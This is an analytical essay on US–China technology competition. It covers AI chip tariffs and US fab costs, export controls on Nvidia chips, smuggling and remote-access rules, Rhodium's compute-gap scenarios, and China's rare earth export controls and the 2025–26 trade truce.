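TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that a chip from the company's Arizona plant costs 50% more to make than one from Taiwan. A 25% tariff could still exceed that extra cost for AI processors, because importers pay it on the price of the chip, and these processors sell for many times what they cost to make. If a chip costs $100 to make in Taiwan and $150 in Arizona, and Nvidia's customers pay $1,000 for it, the tariff could be as much as $250, five times the extra cost of making it in America. The same tariff might not cover the extra cost for cheap chips with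 thin margins.

The main obstacle for AI chips may be manufacturing capacity rather than cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, counts $630 billion of commitments to 140 projects in 28 states, and expects US manufacturing capacity to triple between 2024 and 2032. The United States might then produce nearly 30% of the world's advanced logic chips. Both projections depend partly on subsidies that Congress may not renew.

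Lutnick is more optimistic. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* reports his prediction that American-made chips will reach half of domestic use, up from less than 2% when Trump took office. His department's investigation found that the United States fully manufactures about 10% of the chips it uses, so the 2% probably refers to a narrower group of chips. Nobody can judge the prediction unless both of his numbers cover the same group.

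An AI processor made in a US fab still needs *advanced packaging*, which joins it to fast memory, and most of the factories that do this are in Asia. A chip made in Arizona may have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and come back as an import. In that case, a blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply of American-made chips too, so an AI-first policy that pays for fabs should pay for packaging plants at the same time.

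### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that its chip factories protect them, and worry that giving the factories away would be dangerous. According to this idea, known as the *silicon shield*, China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips that its industry needs, and the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too.

American policy weakens two deterrents to a war over Taiwan. Export controls already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose from a war than it used to. Each new fab in Arizona also gives the United States slightly less reason to fight for Taiwan.

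Taiwan's chip industry has always protected it less than the term "silicon shield" suggests. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the industry, and its leaders might accept an economic disaster to enforce it. The United States has other reasons to defend the island, including Taiwan's position on the sea routes to Japan. Dependence on Taiwanese chips could even make the United States more cautious than it would be with its own fabs, because a president who feared losing the world's supply of AI chips might give in to a blockade to keep the factories running.

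Taiwan would also keep most of the industry. If the United States makes 30% of advanced logic chips in 2032, it will still depend on other countries for much of its supply. TSMC has so far introduced its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan first.

The worry also matters to the United States, because moving factories reduces the damage from an attack but might make one more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attack cuts off Taiwan's chips within a decade, and that America would then lose 90% of its supply of AI processors. The expected loss is 9% of supply. If new American fabs reduce the dependence to 60%, the expected loss falls to 6%, and the chance of an attack would have to rise above 15% for the country to be worse off.

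That calculation covers only the supply of chips. A war over Taiwan could kill huge numbers of people and draw in two nuclear powers, and even a small increase in its likelihood would outweigh any gain in supply security. Someone who believes Taiwan's chip industry helps protect it should want the United States to strengthen its commitment to defend Taiwan while it builds fabs at home, so that the new factories don't look like preparation for leaving.

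## Selling AI chips to China

The January 2026 chip tariff falls mainly on H200s bound for China. Selling chips to China brings in export revenue and increases Nvidia's share of the world market, but it also gives Chinese developers compute. The Trump administration tightened the rules on these sales in April 2025, loosened them that summer and in December, and tightened them again in November 2026.

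### From the first controls to the H20

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It set limits on the chips' processing power and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that loophole by judging chips on processing power, regardless of connection speed. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes a third round of controls in December 2024, which also covered the fast memory that AI chips need.

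After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its processing score is about 2,400, or 15% of the H200's, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB per second, close to the H200's 4,800. To generate each token of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. The H20 therefore runs models surprisingly well, although it is poor for training them.

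In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, and Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion loss. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

This was a sudden change. When the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the H20 decision was "a strategic misstep".

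The 15% share was also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the law that authorises export controls forbids charging for licences. In the end there was little revenue to share, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20s.

### The H200 and the 25% share

In July 2025 Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 to China by saying that China was getting only the company's fourth-best chip. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing score.

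Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials started from a *presumption of denial*, which means they refused a licence unless the applicant gave them a strong reason to grant it. They now decide case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is under both limits and the newer B200 is over both. The exporter also has to show that:

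- American customers won't wait longer for their chips because of the sale, and factories won't divert capacity from chips of similar or better quality for the United States.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay within 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that it doesn't rent the chips to a banned user.
- An independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment in the United States.

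The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia can't use it to ship an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai. The chip has to enter the United States first, and the importer pays the 25% tariff because the chip isn't staying there. The tariff lets the government collect its share without formally taxing an export.

The volume cap is generous at first. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can receive up to 500,000. But the cap counts only American sales of the same product, so it stops growing when American data centres move on to newer chips.

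### What the sales are worth

If Nvidia sold China $20 billion of H200s in a year, those exports would offset 1.6% of the US goods deficit, which was about $1.24 trillion in 2025.

Even that overstates how much the sales would reduce the goods deficit, because the chips come from Taiwan. Suppose $6 billion of the $20 billion pays for manufacturing, packaging and memory in Asia. If Nvidia declares the chips at that cost when they enter the United States, imports rise by $6 billion and exports by $20 billion, so the deficit falls by $14 billion, or 1.1%. If Nvidia declares them at their full sale price, imports and exports both rise by $20 billion and the recorded deficit doesn't change.

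Chip sales to China improve the trade balance most when they do the most harm to the American data-centre build-out. Suppose chips are scarce, and the H200s sold to China would otherwise have gone to a data centre in Texas. Nvidia would have imported them anyway, so imports stay the same while exports rise by the full $20 billion. The trade deficit shrinks because the United States is installing less compute. BIS's supply conditions are sensibly meant to prevent this, but they also limit the benefit to the trade balance.

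If customs officials value the chips at their sale price, the tariff brings in $5 billion, equal to 0.3% of the federal budget deficit of about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025. The tariff also makes American chips more expensive in China, or less profitable to sell there, so it partly works like a Chinese tariff protecting Huawei.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $20 billion buys about 670,000 H200s, which together have as much processing power as 290,000 B200s. That would be an enormous addition to any one company's compute. The revenue matters to Nvidia's shareholders, but it's too small to be a serious reason for or against a national policy, so the case for selling depends on how the sales would affect the AI race.

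### Dependence or denial

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling AI chips to China helps America lead in AI. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that software doesn't run on Huawei's chips without extra work. As long as they can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to switch. If they can't, they will write for Huawei, whose chips will improve as more people use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it more crudely in 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology. On this view, leadership means having the largest share of the world market, and it brings influence because the seller can threaten to stop selling.

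Anthropic and other supporters of controls define leadership differently, as the United States having the best models, and they think it needs far more compute than China to keep them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, partly supports this view. It compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in each layer of AI supply, and rates the two sides level in models, China ahead in energy and raw materials, and the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. If this is right, selling chips to China gives away the G7 group's largest advantage.

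The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) adds that developers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, as well as to train models and serve customers. It expects these advantages to reinforce one another and the capability gap to widen as export controls hinder China.

Chinese models released since then count against that forecast. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built without the newest chips and which nearly matched OpenAI's o1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was competitive with leading American models in July 2026. But neither case shows that compute doesn't matter. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, a country with seven times the compute can use the method too, and still get seven times as much out of it. Chinese developers also had access to American chips through smuggling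 and rental, so their success may show that the controls had gaps.

The two sides also disagree about how sales to China affect Huawei. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, says they take revenue from it. But as long as Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, Huawei sells everything it produces, and an imported H200 adds to Chinese compute without displacing a Huawei chip. Imports would take sales from Huawei only if Chinese factories could later meet demand. This argument for selling is therefore weakest now, when supporters of controls say time matters most.

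It is also hard to make a buyer dependent when it is determined not to be. China was subsidising its own chip industry years before the 2022 controls, but the controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic products. According to a report covered in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026), they also helped China fix weak points in its supply chain. Selling chips now wouldn't remove China's motive to avoid dependence, since Beijing knows Washington could stop the sales again, as it did in April 2025.

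Even if China depended on American chips, the United States would gain less power than Huang suggests. If it banned further sales, chips already installed in China would keep working, and their owners would lose only the ability to expand and to replace old chips. Renting out chips gives the United States much more influence, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer in a day and can partly see how the customer uses the chips. Someone who wants China to depend on American compute should therefore prefer renting to selling.

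ICLE calls the disagreement "a fundamental question about timelines and predictions". Supporters of controls expect AI that builds better AI to arrive soon and want the largest possible lead when it does. Huang expects ordinary progress over many years. If he is right, China's own chip industry will matter more than its access to American chips in 2027. Premise 2 of the argument for putting AI first depends on whether a lead would last once AI can build better AI.

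In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) rejects the goal the two sides share. He argues that talk of national security hides an effort to protect American economic dominance, and quotes a congressional report saying that since 2018 the government has tried to sustain its lead in chips "while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". The quotation shows that slowing China is part of the aim, but not that security is a pretext, because the same chips can train a model that helps hackers or an army. Wilkins' objection is stronger against premise 4, since anyone who cares about people everywhere will count China's lost growth as a harm.

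Export controls also achieve only half of what their supporters want. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy in which controls limit China's compute while industrial policy and partnerships increase America's. A tariff that makes American data centres more expensive works against the second goal.

### How American chips reach China

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, until November 2026 Chinese developers had three ways to draw on American AI besides licensed purchases. They used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American models.

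*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

Part of their evidence is a mismatch in public trade statistics. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a Malaysian company, which sends it on to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it tracks where goods go next, while China records an import from Taiwan because it tracks where goods were made. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

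The mismatch shows only that servers travel through other countries, which ordinary servers can do legally. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and they say only AI servers cost that much. This is good evidence that AI servers take this route, but weaker evidence for the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which also depends on the firm's private data.

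Renting chips abroad was simpler because it was mostly legal. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet isn't an export. When a company rents a chip this way, only data crosses the border. A Chinese company that couldn't import a B200 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

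The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, restated that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. So the legality of a sale in Southeast Asia could depend on who ultimately owns the buyer, which is easy to conceal behind a chain of companies.

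Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the most prominent test of export control enforcement. American officials have investigated since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation and that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Congress in December of his "firm belief" that the company broke no American law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that some lawmakers accused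 him of lying about Nvidia's chip sales in China.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the *Entity List*, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that any had occurred.

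The dates matter more for policy than the unproven allegations. According to a government statement summarised in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June. The government took another 17 months to act. The press has reported that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. If true, this would be a serious problem for any policy of selling chips with conditions, because the conditions depend on officials being willing to upset the seller.

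Scissors and Wong argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". That criticism applies whichever side is right about sales, because Huang's strategy also needs enforcement. A buyer who can get the best chips from smugglers won't depend on licensed ones.

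### The November 2026 rule

The government acted against the remote renting of advanced chips on 16 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November as an *interim final rule*, which applies immediately while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027.

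The rule controls the shipment of chips to the data centre, but still doesn't treat renting them out as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

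"Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, far fewer than developers use to train frontier models. A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting a little computing power from each of many data centres, so the rule adds together centres that operate as one network. Training a model across separate centres is also slow. Small rentals would be more useful for running a finished model, because each centre can serve its own customers.

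Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable, so the operators may challenge them.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This arrangement protects America's lead in compute and helps American cloud companies, but American chipmakers may lose sales to local operators, who will look for other suppliers if licences take too long.

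The rule has already affected trade. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of the affected customers were presumably doing nothing wrong.

Enforcement will still be difficult. The same chips can train a recommendation system or a language model, so officials need to know what a customer is running. Because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, a dishonest supplier has a reason not to ask, although the rule requires careful checks on customers.

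The rule also leaves a large gap, because it governs chips shipped abroad or transferred in other countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export control law to remote access. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) mentions other possible bills, on tracking chips and on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200.

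Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on 29 November that the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who concede that tighter controls could restrict access to advanced computing power but expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips.

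### Rhodium's two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) examines where the two strategies might lead. It measures the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they smuggle or rent.

In the *transactional* scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the *strict* scenario, the government enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how fast Chinese companies increase their own chip production:

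| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium finds that strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap between American and Chinese compute, from 6 times to 12. If American compute is the same either way, about half of the compute Chinese firms would have without strict enforcement would come from sources that strict enforcement closes.

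The choice of strategy matters most in 2027. By 2030 the result also depends heavily on Chinese factories, for a reason that is easy to see in a formula. Let $U$ be American compute, $D$ the compute that Chinese firms get from chips made in China, and $F$ what they get from American chips by any route:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{U}{D + F}$$

Chinese factories can add only a limited amount to $D$ by 2027, so $F$ makes a large difference. By 2030 they could add much more, and many of the American chips that Chinese firms hold today will be obsolete. Strict enforcement also makes $F$ small. The gap then depends almost entirely on $D$, and because the denominator is small, small changes in it can change the ratio a lot.

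The swing from 17 to 5 therefore looks more dramatic than the change in Chinese compute behind it. Set American compute in 2030 at 100 in every case and turn Rhodium's ratios around:

| Chinese compute in 2030 (United States = 100) | Slow growth in Chinese chips | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 20 | 33 |
| Strict | 6 | 20 |

American policy and Chinese chip production matter about equally for how much compute China has by 2030. Fast growth in that production adds 13 or 14 units whichever strategy the United States chooses. The transactional strategy also adds 13 or 14 units, regardless of how fast Chinese production grows.

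Huang argues that strict controls push China to make more chips. If he is completely right, so that strict enforcement leads to fast growth in Chinese production and the transactional strategy to slow growth, the lead in 2030 is 5 times under either policy. If he is wrong and Chinese production grows at the same rate regardless, strict enforcement gives the larger lead, at 17 times rather than 5 if growth is slow, or 5 times rather than 3 if it is fast. On Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement gives at least as large a lead in 2030 in every case, and a much larger one in 2027.

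The best reply on Huang's behalf is that two fivefold gaps in compute can be very different, depending on who made China's chips. On the transactional path, much of China's compute consists of American chips that Washington could switch off or stop replacing. On the strict path with fast growth, most of it consists of Chinese chips, and Chinese factories will keep making more after 2030. Someone who expects the decisive years to come in the 2030s could reasonably accept a smaller lead now to slow Chinese chip production. This reply holds only if access to American chips slows that production, which China's efforts to become self-reliant make doubtful.

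How fast Chinese production grows also depends on other controls. The most advanced chip factories use lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which doesn't sell its best ones to China. Chinese factories can make AI chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and spoils more chips. They also don't have enough fast memory. If these problems last, Chinese production will probably grow slowly even if the United States strictly limits chip sales. The United States would then gain more by persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to keep restricting machines and memory than by adding another rule on chip sales.

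The gap in national compute also poorly predicts the gap between the best models. Several American developers share the American total, and cloud companies use much of it to serve ordinary customers. If the Chinese government concentrated the country's compute in one laboratory, that laboratory could have more than a seventeenth of the compute its strongest American rival has. But this would leave less for everyone else in China, which would hurt widespread use of AI.

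Rhodium thinks the US is more likely to follow an inconsistent mix of the two strategies than to commit to either. Fear of Chinese retaliation, including over minerals, discourages strict enforcement, and influence in the White House keeps shifting between the two camps. An inconsistent policy could turn out worse than either strategy applied consistently, because threats to cut off sales give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei while leaving them time to buy American chips until the US acts.

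## Rare earths and the trade truce between the US and China

China can respond to American chip controls by withholding rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in deposits rich enough to mine, and their similarity makes them hard to separate from one another.

Permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency. The most powerful common type contains neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep it magnetic at high temperatures. Motors with these magnets drive electric cars, move the fins that steer missiles, spin the fans and hard disks in data centres, and position silicon wafers in lithography machines. Chipmakers also coat the inside of their etching chambers with yttrium oxide, and erbium amplifies light in long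 fibre-optic cables.

### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earth ore contains many of the metals mixed together. After the mine has crushed and concentrated the ore, a refinery separates it into pure oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, then alloys, then magnets. China's share is much larger at the later stages:

| Stage | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Reserves | 52% in 2025 |
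| Mining | 69% in 2025 (60% in 2024 for magnet rare earths alone) |
| Refining | 91% in 2024, 85% in 2025 |
| Magnets | 94% in 2024, up from about 50% in 2005 |

The figures for reserves and total mining come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on AI supply chains and industrial policy. The 2025 refining figure comes from Enlit, an energy trade publication, and the rest come from the IEA.

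The United States mines 13% of the world's rare earths at a single site in California, but the site's owner, MP Materials, long sent much of the concentrate to China for processing. Brazil has a quarter of the world's reserves and mines almost none of them. Akimitsu concludes that the concentration of the industry in China was "built, not found". China's main advantage is its refineries and magnet factories, although Feffer (2026) writes in *The Dawn of a New Cold War* that "China has the rocks, and America has the chips". This is better for other countries than an advantage in ore would be, because they can build refineries and factories of their own.

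### From chip controls to a truce

In December 2024 the United States widened its chip controls. The next day China banned the export to the United States of antimony and two metals that chipmakers use, gallium and germanium. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or briefly closed factories.

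The two governments spent the next few months trading concessions. In late May the Commerce Department restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in early July it lifted the restriction as part of a deal that included rare earths. That month the administration also agreed to license H20 sales, which Lutnick said was part of the deal on magnets.

On 30 September BIS published the *Affiliates Rule*, which extended export controls to any company at least 50% owned by firms on the Entity List and certain other lists. Until then, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List could buy American technology by setting up a subsidiary that wasn't on it. The rule mattered less for advanced AI chips, because exporters already needed a licence to sell those to any company with a Chinese parent. Its main effect would have been on chipmaking equipment, parts and software.

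China responded on 9 October with much broader controls. It added five rare earths to its list, along with processing equipment and technology. It also required licences for foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. The United States has long applied its own chip rules to foreign-made products in the same way. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

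Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Each side suspended its newest controls for about a year, and both have since extended the suspensions:

| Measure | Imposed by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 rare earth controls | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
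| Export ban on 16 American organisations | China | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | China | Still in force |

The dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026).

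China therefore kept the controls that had already hurt carmakers and suspended others that had barely begun. The seven elements that still need licences include dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for high-performance magnets (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

A year after Busan, American rare earth imports were still nearly 75% below their pre-restriction level, according to CSIS research reported in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). These figures exclude rare earths that arrive inside finished goods, such as a magnet in a Taiwanese server fan, so American industry hasn't lost three-quarters of its supply. But China can still limit American access during a truce by granting licences slowly.

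### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without settling the dispute. In Beijing in May, they agreed to seek "constructive strategic stability". After a September summit in Washington, the United States had secured only a short extension of the truce, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* reported that the leaders made no headway on mineral restrictions that had disrupted military and commercial supply chains.

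The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, covered about $60 billion of possible tariff cuts (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). It produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)). Trump and Xi plan to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

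Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted chip supplies to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. China still extended its suspension of the gallium ban on 24 November. Six days after the summit, the United States proposed new Section 301 tariffs on China and 13 other economies. So China's power over minerals hasn't stopped the United States from tightening its chip rules. But Beijing may be saving its response for January, when the suspensions expire.

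### How a chokepoint works

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that one country can cut others off. Akimitsu traces the theory to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that when a country depends on trade more than its partner does, the partner gains political power over it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman added that a government that controls a central point in a network can also watch who uses it. China's licences let officials refuse a shipment and also learn who wants it and why.

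To compare chokepoints, Akimitsu uses the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), which adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares $s_i$:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 when each company counts as a supplier. Rare earths, with countries as the suppliers, score 3,394 for reserves, 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for refining. One country's 90% share of refining is enough to produce the 8,100, since 0.9 squared is 0.81. Akimitsu's refining figure is for 2024, and an 85% share would lower it to roughly 7,200.

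The index measures how few suppliers there are but not how much harm they could do. If an input makes up a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta$ times that percentage. The IEA estimates that tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. But a car can't leave the factory without its magnets, and a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars can't leave without a fan. The danger is therefore losing the supply, which a government will overlook if it watches only prices.

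### When using a chokepoint helps others escape it

A country that cuts off supplies gives its customers a reason to find other ones. Whether they do depends on how often they expect it to happen again. Suppose a refinery outside China needs an average of $80 a kilogram to cover its costs. The price is $50 in normal years and $250 during an embargo. If $r$ is the share of years with an embargo, the refinery is worth building when

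$$50(1 - r) + 250r > 80$$

which means $r$ has to exceed 15%. (The prices are invented.) Investors who expect an embargo one year in ten will stay out, because the average price is $70. If a new embargo persuades them to expect one year in five, the average rises to $90 and they will build. So China gets the most from its chokepoint by threatening often enough to win concessions but rarely enough to keep investors below the threshold. A truce helps it do this.

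China can also discourage investors by cutting prices. If China lowered the normal price to $30 once the refinery opened, the average price with an embargo one year in five would be $74, and the refinery would lose money. Akimitsu cites the example of gallium, which Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A new refinery also competes with Chinese companies that have had decades to reduce their costs.

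China's recent restrictions have encouraged some investment. After China began licensing gallium exports in 2023, companies announced projects to recover the metal in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. These projects don't need new mines, because the material that alumina refineries process already contains gallium. According to the IEA, dysprosium and terbium now cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. This price gap gives companies a strong reason to build outside China if they expect it to last.

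After fifteen years of effort, Japan has reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths but not ended it. When China restricted exports in 2010, Japanese companies and their government responded by cutting the country's rare earth use by 30%. In January 2026, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, and CSIS finds that Japan and the United States have suffered most from China's selective controls.

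### What this means for an AI-first policy

The United States was ahead of China in AI chips, yet it gave up part of its control over chip technology because its carmakers couldn't get magnets. The clearest evidence is the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which began and is now due to end at the same time as China's suspension of its October controls. The decision to allow H20 sales to China is weaker evidence because Nvidia was lobbying for it anyway. How much the United States lost depends on whether its chip controls worked. If Nvidia's Jensen Huang is right that selling to China helps America, it gave up very little.

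Preston Byrne's proposal to abolish tariffs and put AI first would have avoided some of the conflict. China imposed its April 2025 rare earth licences in response to American tariffs, but its gallium ban and October controls followed American technology controls. Even without tariffs, a government that restricts chips to protect its lead in AI has to expect retaliation.

A better defence of AI-first policy is that it should include rare earths. A government that wants to keep building data centres should protect every input it can't replace, however small. ITIF's plan to support advanced industries as a group wouldn't necessarily do this, because refining rare earths is a small, dirty business that few people would call advanced. The government would need to look for inputs with few suppliers and no good substitute. Neodymium magnets, for example, are about ten times as strong as ferrite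 magnets, which contain no rare earths.

### Building supply outside China

The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to rise 50% by 2035. It compares that demand with what existing producers will be able to supply after their planned expansions, and separately estimates total capacity if the projects companies have announced also go ahead:

| Stage | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing producers could meet | Capacity with announced projects, in tonnes of rare earths |
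|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 50% | Over 50,000 |
| Refining | About 25% | Under 40,000 |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | Well below 20% | About 18,000 |

Without more magnet factories, other countries could mine and refine their own rare earths and still have to send much of the material to China.

The most ambitious American remedy combines a government stake with a price floor. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the Chinese price at the time. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. China can no longer bankrupt the company by cutting prices, although it can make the guarantee expensive for the government. MP Materials plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028, which would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets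 a year. Such magnets are about 30% rare earths, so 10,000 tonnes would contain roughly 3,000 tonnes of rare earths, a sixth of the 18,000 tonnes in the table.

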